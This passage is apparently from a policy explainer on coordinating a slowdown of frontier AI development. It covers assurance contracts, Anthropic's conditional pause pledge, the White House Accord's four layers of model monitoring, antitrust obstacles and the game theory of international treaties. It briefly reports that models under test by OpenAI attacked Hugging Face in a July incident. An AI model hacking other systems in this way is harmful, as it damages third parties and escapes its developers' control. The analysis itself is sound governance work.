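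The sponsor of a bonus for an AI pause would need a lot of money, because a few million dollars would hardly affect the decision of a company the size of Anthropic. A government is the most plausible sponsor. In the earlier variant of the example, each pause is worth a further 20 to people outside the companies, so five pauses would bring the public 100. The government would owe at most 2, if four developers signed and the fifth refused. Taxpayers might still object to paying some of the world's richest companies because a pause had not happened. The OpenAI Foundation also has money and a public mission, but it controls one of the companies that would have to sign.

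A developer might also sign only to collect the bonus, because it expects a rival to refuse. That is harmless if the contract would force the developer to pause once everyone signed. If the developer could still back out, the sponsor would be paying for a promise that can't be enforced.

### Anthropic's conditional statement

No frontier developer had publicly signed an assurance contract by December 2026. The nearest equivalent is in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that, if systems for verifying a slowdown existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", but only if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

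Several parts of this are loose:

- *Commitment.* "Expect" makes the sentence a forecast of Anthropic's own behaviour. If the forecast turns out wrong, Anthropic owes nobody anything. None of the three conditional promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July takes this form either.
- *Verification.* The necessary systems do not exist. Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever quietly continued could inherit the lead. It has undertaken to help build the systems, so it has some influence over whether its own condition comes true.
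- *Membership.* Anthropic gives no names and no number. It says elsewhere in the essay that a meaningful pause needs several well-resourced laboratories in several countries, which would seem to require Chinese participation.
- *Terms.* Anthropic says that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but does not propose answers.

A promise with so many conditions may never take effect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the proposal an extremely complex process of arms control and expresses doubt that the race can slow. Arithmetic supports that doubt. If four rivals must all join, and each independently has an 80% chance of joining, the chance that all four join is 41%. With nine rivals, it is 13%. And if every developer promises to slow down only if the others do, they can all keep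 that promise without any of them slowing down.

Some sceptics also questioned Anthropic's motive. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported that the call came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and that such announcements could look like business strategy to these sceptics. The timing proves little, but the call would be weak evidence of Anthropic's intentions whenever it was made. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the example, a developer that meant to carry on would make the same call, because it gains 1.5 from each rival that pauses. In the stag hunt version, it would gain nothing by misleading the others, since one model still running removes the benefit for everyone.

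Anthropic replies that a pause by one company, though achievable immediately, would mostly just change who is in front. On that view, a conditional promise is worth more than an unconditional one that the company will drop under pressure, as Anthropic did in February. But Anthropic could make its conditional promise much tighter by naming the rivals, requiring most of them to pause instead of all, and saying what evidence would satisfy it. It could also promise to match, week for week, any pause that those rivals could show they had made. That promise would come due after one week, and it would follow Schelling's advice to divide a large exchange into small instalments.

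### From the employees' letter to the White House Accord

In July 2026 *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to help develop the kind of tools that Anthropic's condition depends on. Several company leaders signed the statement, including Amodei, but it doesn't commit them or their employers to slow anything down. One signer, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may become necessary. Common knowledge matters in a stag hunt, where developers hold back only if they believe the others will. Schulman also wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

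On Saturday 12 September, the heads of four leading developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, chairman of Google DeepMind, called the essay's direction correct.

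They did not agree on a mechanism. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators (outside inspectors with access close to an employee's), then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Musk recirculated his suggestion that competitors review one another's models before release, and Hassabis already had a plan for an industry standards body that would test them, as Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports. Altman adopted the idea of embedded evaluators. The next day he added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

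None of them said how much slower they would go, either. Altman wrote that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", in a post quoted by the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Rivals cannot check such a promise, because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did not endorse the call. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports his argument that laboratories already have a strong incentive to correct their models, since customers will not buy a dangerous product. That argument is reasonable for dangers to customers but does not cover dangers to everyone else. For example, OpenAI was testing, not selling, the models that attacked Hugging Face.

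David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the call had been a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Both companies later stopped some work voluntarily. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei had not asked anyone to halt releases, so this does not show that Google ignored the call. Hassabis had also promised nothing specific enough for Google to break.

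The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its terms at length. Each company undertakes to provide four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and prevent them from hacking other systems;
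2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it may make sense to turn the measures into law later.

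The Accord contains no trigger, no duty to pause, no funding and no penalty. It requires companies to fix problems that the controls reveal, which is the closest it comes to a trigger, but it does not define a level of danger at which work must stop. Each company pays for its own auditors, and nobody contributes to the costs of a company that pauses or of the people a model harms. Each company is responsible for its own technology whether or not the others comply, so the commitment is not conditional and has no participation threshold. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord also sets no common auditor or testing method. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

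Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It may also have some legal force, because the FTC can act against deception. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* presents this as a real means of enforcement. But the FTC could only hold the companies to what they promised. It might act against a signatory that never hired an auditor, but a company that kept training a dangerous model after a careful audit would not have broken its promise.

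### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

On 21 September 2026, Scripps News reported an antitrust suit over the calls for a slowdown (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The suit accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. Under American law, similar conduct alone does not prove an agreement, and the executives had spoken separately and in public. A signed contract to pause would be much easier to challenge in court because it would itself be evidence of an agreement.

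Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most of them by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. But they condemn some kinds *per se*, meaning without hearing any justification. These include price-fixing and agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a coordinated pause would look much like an agreement to limit output, because rivals would be promising each other to hold back their products.

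Safety may be no defence even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineers' association defended its ban on members bidding against each other on price by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court called this argument a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition is good for buyers. Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable towards AI developers, because the people at risk are mostly not their customers. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more confident. According to Clubic, he argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition.

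The risk depends on how the developers design the pause. Felstead grades the versions in Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme:

- Voluntary pausing raises little concern, because each developer decides for itself and there is no agreement.
- A pausing agreement between the developers carries the greatest risk of *per se* treatment.
- A mutual auditor, with which each developer signs a separate contract, is easier to defend. One company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.
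- A legal duty largely removes the problem, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy.

The commitment, notice, verification and penalties that would make a pause hold are also proof that the companies have an agreement. An assurance contract puts all of them in writing, along with the number of competitors that must join before it takes effect.

An agreement's legal risk also depends on its wording and purpose. The law firm Holland & Knight distinguishes an agreement to slow down collectively from one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the laboratories limited their options by calling for a slowdown, Clubic reports. They could have proposed common safety protocols and let any delay follow from those. This might help in court, but a protocol works as a pause only if it delays someone,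 and a judge may still treat it as an agreement to slow down if everyone understands that to be its purpose.

A developer's lawyers may advise against joining even if they expect to win an antitrust suit. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, class actions tend to follow, and state attorneys general can sue whatever the federal authorities decide. The case could last for years.

### Getting permission for a joint slowdown

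The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects some joint work, though Holland & Knight describes the protection as only partial. Congress passed it in 1984 to encourage shared research, and later extended it to joint production and to bodies that develop standards. Courts must judge a qualifying venture by the rule of reason, and if its members notify the federal antitrust authorities, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual rather than triple damages. But the Act does not cover agreements that restrict a member's research outside the venture, unless the restriction protects the venture's own secrets. AI developers could therefore use it for a joint laboratory that studies how to catch deceptive models, but not for a promise to halve their capability research in the meantime.

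Developers can also use the Justice Department's business review procedure, in which companies describe a plan in advance and the department replies with a letter saying whether it currently intends to challenge it. A favourable letter would not stop customers or states from suing. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, has said that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The department and the FTC could also issue general guidance, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014. That guidance reassured companies that wanted to share technical information about threats, but it leaves open whether they may coordinate their pace of development or release dates.

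A government-sponsored agreement would offer stronger protection. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they join a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors for national defence. The Attorney General must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 in 2020 to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment during the pandemic. Those suppliers were trying to get more goods to people faster, so using the same power to hold products back would be harder to justify. An agreement would also need the president's support, and Trump's administration has generally wanted American AI to move faster.

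The companies would prefer a new antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad one that would let them coordinate a slowdown. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

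The two sides are partly talking about different things. Kanter is probably right about shared tests, threat reports and research. But the measure that would gain time is a promise by five competitors to stop training, and nobody in authority has said that it is legal. Felstead favours a narrow mechanism, with conditions that exclude ordinary collusion, over a general exemption for AI companies. An exemption could, for example, apply only to a pause that a government agency had requested, expire when the pause ended, and require an official to attend every meeting.

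### The position in Europe

Companies with American permission would still have to comply with EU competition law, which applies to agreements that affect the European market wherever the companies are based. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that limit production or technical development. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks this rule up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

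An agreement can escape the prohibition if it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary, and leaves enough competition in place. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, and prove it if challenged. A short pause with a clear safety purpose might meet the first three conditions. Meeting the fourth would be hard if the pause covered every frontier developer, but the pause may not work without full coverage.

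Some carmakers cooperated on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion, according to Clubic. The case doesn't match an AI pause exactly, because the carmakers agreed to hold back a safety improvement, while AI developers would hold back capability to gain time for safety. It is more of a warning about common safety standards, which could become illegal if companies treat them as a ceiling.

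In the other case, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2008, Irish beef processors planned to cut their industry's capacity by a quarter, with the companies that stayed in business compensating those that left. The Court held that the object of the plan was to restrict competition, even though the industry had too much capacity. AI developers that kept working and paid a rival to pause would have to justify a similar arrangement.

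### Legislation that binds every domestic developer

A statute can require all of a country's developers to slow down without asking any of them to sign, so there is no holdout to pay off and no private agreement for an antitrust court to examine. Suppose three of the five developers in the example are American and a law makes all three pause. Each American developer nets 0.5 and each foreign developer gets 4.5, as under a contract with a threshold of three, but no American company can try to be one of the outsiders. Getting the foreign developers to join takes an agreement between countries.

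Amodei set out five principles for such a law in November 2026. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises them:

1. Developers must assess the risks of an advanced model before they train it or use it internally.
2. Independent testers examine models, and the government can block those it considers unsafe.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company.
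4. A powerful new model may not help to build its successors for a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.
5. Developers must meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

The last two would slow development directly. The others mostly produce information, though the power to block a model would let the government act on that information. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their lack of reasonable care even if they complied with the law. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Liability gives a developer a reason to do more than the statute requires, while a statute can stop a model before it causes harm.

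Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a think tank on AI and law, agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. He says the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei now says he will make passing the five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests testing Anthropic's commitment by writing the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether the company publicly backs it.

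Lobbying for a binding law would be a better test of a developer's sincerity than any promise to pause. American companies may lobby together for a law without breaching the Sherman Act, even if the law would restrict competition, so antitrust is no excuse for not doing so. A developer that helps pass a binding law also gives up the ability to back out later, which it keeps when it only publishes a policy.

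### Whether the rules would protect incumbents

Sacks has accused Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly and of using the request for an exemption as a pretext for a cartel. The Los Angeles Times quotes a written response to Amodei's essay from Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere. Gomez objected that a handful of powerful laboratories in one country would be agreeing on shared standards and on how fast the technology may advance. He argued that if AI is as consequential as they say, a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write its rules behind an antitrust waiver.

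Regulation could shut out competitors in two ways. Testing, audits and legal advice have fixed costs, which a trillion-dollar company can pay more easily than a new one. A government power to block models could also hurt open-weight developers most, because they cannot recall a released model. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's plan to a drug company designing an approval process so costly that generic drugs never reach the market. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says Amodei devotes pages to keeping AI under control but none to controlling the officials who could switch it off.

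The objection is strong against a private agreement, in which the incumbents would set their rivals' speed, but weaker against a law, because legislators can hear from challengers and spare smaller companies the strictest duties, as California did in SB 53. Its strength also depends on the particular rules. A waiting period that applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities slows the leaders most and gives everybody else time to catch up, whereas requiring expensive tests of every new entrant would help the leaders stay ahead. Amodei's principles could lead to either kind of law, and the essay leaves most of that choice to Congress.

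A company can also profit from a rule that the public needs. Anthropic's motives are a good reason to exclude its lawyers from drafting the rule, but they are not evidence that the waiting period is too long or that the tests are unnecessary.

### The case for a ban

Others think Amodei's plan would permit far too much. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until the United States has comprehensive federal rules. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, says the proposed waiting periods would still let progress become dramatically faster than it is today. According to Common Dreams, Westover and his colleague Nathan Sheffield fear that approving models case by case would let companies continue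 dangerously with official endorsement.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, makes the most uncompromising argument. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. If that is right, a developer that passes every test on Amodei's list is still building something that nobody should build, and a delay of 60 to 90 days would only postpone the likely catastrophe.

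Amodei opposes stopping AI development for the same reasons he opposes a general pause, including his fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be made safe, or of how Anthropic would discover that it could not. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If so, Amodei disagrees with those who want a ban mainly about whether China would join and how anyone could check. Otherwise, they disagree about the danger itself, a disagreement that no treaty would settle.

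A ban also needs a definition of what it prohibits. The Sanders–Casar bill refers to AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, but models already surpass most people at some tasks and fail at others, so somebody would have to decide when a system met that description. The bill's temporary pause would stop advanced development without waiting for that decision. The pause would burden American developers far more than a waiting period would, and an American law could not impose the same burden on their Chinese competitors. MIRI accepts that a ban in one country is not enough, and its researchers have drafted an international agreement to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

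## Agreements between states

An agreement that covers Chinese developers as well as American ones has to be between governments, and no higher authority can enforce it. A state can refuse to sign, and one that has signed can usually leave on a few months' notice. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each state must be better off joining than staying out, and better off complying than cheating.

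### Why such treaties tend to be small or shallow

Scott Barrett worked out how many states can belong to a self-enforcing treaty in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). In his model, identical states first decide whether to join. The members then do what is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. The treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

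If the five developers in the running example are states, only a treaty with three members is stable. Each member of that treaty nets 0.5. If one left, the other two would each lose 1 by pausing, so they would stop and the leaver would get nothing. No member therefore has a reason to leave. In a treaty of four, each member nets 2, but a member that leaves gets 4.5, because the other three still net 0.5 each by pausing and so continue.

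An assurance contract with a threshold of five dealt with this through the threat that nobody would pause if anyone refused. That threat is weak among states because a holdout knows that the other four would each gain 2 by signing a new treaty without it.

The table varies the benefit that one state's pause brings to each of the five, and keeps the cost at 4.

| Benefit of one pause to each state | Members of the stable treaty | Total gain if all five pause | Total gain under the stable treaty |
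|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 17.5 | 10.5 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 42.5 | 17 |

The more a pause is worth, the fewer states have to take part to make it worthwhile for those in the treaty. Each member then matters less to the treaty's survival and has more reason to leave. Barrett therefore concludes that a treaty can attract nearly every state when there is little to gain from it, but only a few when there is a lot. In one version of the model, a stable treaty never has more than three members, however many states there are.

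Governments can get more states to sign a treaty by requiring less of each. Barrett showed in *Consensus Treaties* (2002) that states may do better with a treaty that everyone joins, even if each does less than would be best for the group. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly keep their treaties partly because most treaties require little that the members would not have done anyway. A long list of signatories to an AI treaty would therefore be poor evidence that any of them had slowed down.

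Barrett's result depends on the assumptions that the states are alike, that they know the costs and benefits, and that each contribution adds to the total. It also assumes that states can see who has contributed but cannot punish or pay those outside the agreement. In AI, the states are not alike, and this helps because a few of them hold most of the computing capacity. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, so a treaty between the United States and China could cover about 90% of it.

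With only two members, each also knows that the treaty ends if it leaves. Suppose a state that pauses loses 4 units a month, but its pause benefits each state by 3. If both pause, each gains a net 2 a month. A state that secretly carries on gains 3 a month until the other finds out and resumes, after which both get nothing. Over a year, complying yields 24, so cheating is better only if it stays hidden for more than eight months. The threat to resume is believable because a state that pauses alone has a net loss of 1 a month.

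The bigger risk to a US–China agreement is that one country might cheat secretly, rather than openly stay out and collect the benefits. The calculation also depends on the gains from cheating arriving month by month. If two months of secret work could produce a system that permanently decided the contest, the loss of future cooperation would not deter either country.

### Trade penalties in the ozone treaty and the climate club

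The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, because they destroy the ozone layer. Its drafters reduced the benefit of staying out of the treaty by restricting trade with non-members. From 1990, members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members, and they later had to ban exports of CFCs to them and trade with them in products that contained the gases. Non-members that could show they were keeping to the limits were exempt. The treaty took effect only after 11 states with at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption had ratified it.

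The five-state example shows why a treaty should combine a trade penalty with an entry threshold. Pausing still lowers a state's payoff by 2.5 compared with continuing, but if members stop trading with outsiders, an outsider also loses 1 for each member. This ignores what the members themselves lose. An outsider that faces two members loses 2 in trade and stays out. One that faces three loses 3, so it joins, and the last state then joins too because it would lose 4. Once all five are in, a state that left would gain 2.5 and lose 4. The penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and an entry threshold of three ensures that no state has to pause or give up trade until the treaty has enough members to draw in the rest.

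Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Barrett gives the trade restrictions much of the credit, but it also helped that industry found substitutes for CFCs fairly quickly, that the United States stood to gain enough from a healthier ozone layer to act alone, and that a fund paid poorer members' costs.

William Nordhaus proposed a similar device for greenhouse gases in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Club members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus modeled the world as 15 regions and found that no club held together without the tariff. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few percent was enough for nearly complete membership. At $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff could not keep every region in the club.

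Members are also willing to impose the tariff, because it raises revenue and can lower the prices that foreign sellers charge before tax. A threat to pollute more in response to a free rider is less convincing, because carrying it out would hurt the members themselves.

### Chips, cloud access and markets

Advanced chips are the obvious counterpart for AI. American companies design most of them, a Taiwanese company makes them and a Dutch company builds the machines needed to make them, so a few governments could cut off an outsider's supply. Members could also stop outsiders from renting computing power in members' data centres or selling AI services to members' citizens. These penalties would most affect a middle-sized country that hoped to build a frontier model with imported chips.

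They work less well on China, whose membership matters most after that of the United States. One reason is that Washington already withholds the best chips from China, whatever China does. In the example, losing trade changes a state's decision only because joining restores the trade. American policy in November 2026 offered no such exchange. A new rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using them in data centres there, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. That week President Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. On those terms, China would get the chips whether or not it had held back.

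The United States could promise other states chips in return for restraint, but a state would also need chips to break the agreement. Renting out computing power would be safer, because the owner can see roughly how customers use it and can cut off their access.

China can also retaliate, which gives it leverage that few countries outside the ozone treaty had. The White House's account of the September summit mentions American worries about shortages of rare earths and other critical minerals. Beijing also threatened countermeasures against the November chip rule.

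Cutting a country off from CFCs gave it more reason to switch to the substitutes, which was the purpose of the treaty, whereas cutting a country off from chips gives it more reason to build its own. Once it succeeds, the penalty no longer has any effect. Denying market access has a similar weakness, because people can download an open-weight model without any company selling it to them.

Nordhaus's club collapsed when joining cost countries more than paying the tariff. A government that expects superintelligence to determine who dominates the world will not give it up to avoid a tariff of a few percent on its exports.

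### Four proposals

The most detailed draft is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely. The AI Futures Project's Plan A is a negotiated international slowdown. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would let frontier development continue under audit until auditors found an unacceptable risk. Amodei's September essay describes four levels of possible agreements with China, from least to most ambitious.

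| Proposal | What brings the limits into force | Members | Main obligations | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | The treaty's entry into force | The United States and China lead; eventually all states | No training above 10²⁴ computing operations; approval and monitoring from 10²²; limits on research | When superintelligence can be built safely, possibly decades later |
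| Plan A | A pause in AI research, followed by a negotiated deal | The United States and China above all | Many years of slower development | When developers know with high confidence how to build dangerous systems safely |
| Conditional treaty | A model passes a computing threshold, which leads to audits; an unacceptable risk leads to a pause | States whose AI safety institutes form a network | Audits of models, security and governance | When the institutes accept the risk |
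| Amodei's levels | Agreement on each level | The United States and other democracies, with authoritarian states | From a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause | Governments can settle at any level |

Scher and colleagues' draft would strictly limit the computing used to train AI models. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025, each took roughly four to five times as much as the draft would allow, so nobody could train their equivalents again. Existing models could stay in use. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. The draft also prohibits some research, because better methods could still make small training runs dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks including lost benefits from AI, losses for industry and financial markets, and the end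 of the American lead.

The conditional treaty is much easier to join than the MIRI draft. A government that thinks the danger is remote expects to pay for audits and little else, which was Karnofsky's argument for if-then commitments. The main sacrifice comes later, and a state is most likely to break the treaty when a network of mostly foreign institutes tells it to stop its best project just as that project becomes valuable. The MIRI draft requires the sacrifice from the first day, so fewer states would sign, but members would find out early which states were complying.

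Plan A differs from the others mainly in its order of events. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard for a deal, which could be Plan A or the MIRI draft. American developers would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. This fallback, Plan B, gives China a reason to negotiate, but it could also persuade China that the United States had been preparing to resume all along.

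Amodei's levels begin with what states can most easily agree on. A ban on AI-assisted bioweapons requires them to give up little, since no government wants terrorists to make a plague with a chatbot's help. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, at the third level, would require them to give up much more. Amodei compares it to the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that satellites can count missiles but can't measure a rate of self-improvement, and that a data centre training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. It considers the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 a better guide, because the treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which others could detect from a distance, and left out underground tests, which they could not.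 Limits on chips or on the size of training runs come closer to being detectable in this way than a speed limit does.

None of these plans can stop a sovereign state from leaving. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The shorter estimates of the gap between leading American and Chinese models are about three months, so an AI treaty would need a longer notice period and some physical obstacle to a quick exit. Gathering chips into monitored facilities would help, since other members would notice if a state took them back.

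### Sharing benefits with states that accept limits

Strategic benefit-sharing gives states a reason to join an agreement besides avoiding penalties. The leading states offer money, computing power or access to their models to governments that accept limits. Dennis, Manning and colleagues, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), list encouraging states to accept limits as one of several reasons to share benefits, along with helping poorer countries grow. Scher and colleagues would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and reserve sanctions for states that these benefits do not persuade.

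In the example, three members can pay a fourth state to join and leave all four better off. The fourth state gets 4.5 by staying out and 2 by joining, so it needs more than 2.5 to join. Its pause would be worth 1.5 to each of the three members, or 4.5 in total. If each member pays 1, the newcomer ends up with 5 instead of 4.5, and each member with 1 instead of 0.5.

But the state that took the payment has 5 and those that paid have 1, so a member now has a reason to leave and wait for a better offer. *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco, 1993) found that payments can enlarge a treaty only if some states have committed themselves to staying in. For AI, the United States would have to bind itself before it could pay other states for restraint.

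The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers states help with peaceful nuclear power in exchange for giving up the bomb. India, which never joined the treaty, showed the risk of sharing technology in 1974, when it tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The benefits offered in an AI agreement differ in how easily a state that cheats could keep them. Nobody can recall model weights once another government has a copy. Online access to a model or yearly payments can stop the day a member is caught cheating, so withdrawing them also works as a penalty.

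Benefit-sharing is most promising for countries that have no realistic chance of leading in AI. Many of them lack the computing power for a frontier model and mainly want good access and a say in the rules. Benefit-sharing is less promising for China, which has its own frontier developers that give many of their models away. China lacks chips, but those are the benefit Washington least wants to share.

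### Where Washington and Beijing stand

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump dismissed attempts to slow AI as a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). He was due to discuss AI with Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that he wrote beforehand that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he again opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

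Chinese officials objected to Amodei's essay, which calls for cooperation with China on pacing but also for continued limits on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. In an editorial described in The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" against China. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and vicious competition would disrupt the global governance of AI.

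Neither response rejects limits on AI as such. Xi said in Washington that AI must always remain under human control, and in Shenzhen he asked for closer coordination on its safety risks. Beijing also wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A government that planned to race could make all of these statements, but they show that Trump was wrong, or at least premature, to say China's position was the same as his.

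The Chinese complaint has some merit, given the incentives. A treaty can enforce itself only if China gains by joining, and China gains less from terms meant to keep it permanently in second place. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the follower races when it sees a sprint as its only chance. The New Indian Express uses that model to argue that Amodei relies too much on chip controls, since the follower stops racing when it comes to fear a catastrophe more. That would be a reason to share evidence of danger with Beijing. Evidence like the July attack might change minds, and Chinese officials did not have to rely on an American company's account of it, because METR had published its own investigation.

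In November 2024, the United States and China agreed that decisions about nuclear weapons should not be delegated to AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, after the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and no autonomous AI in major military actions. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control.

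### What the incident channel requires

At the September summit, the United States and China also agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI ...", according to the text reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House announced the agreement on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The press likened the channel to the nuclear hotline. The two countries also set up a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

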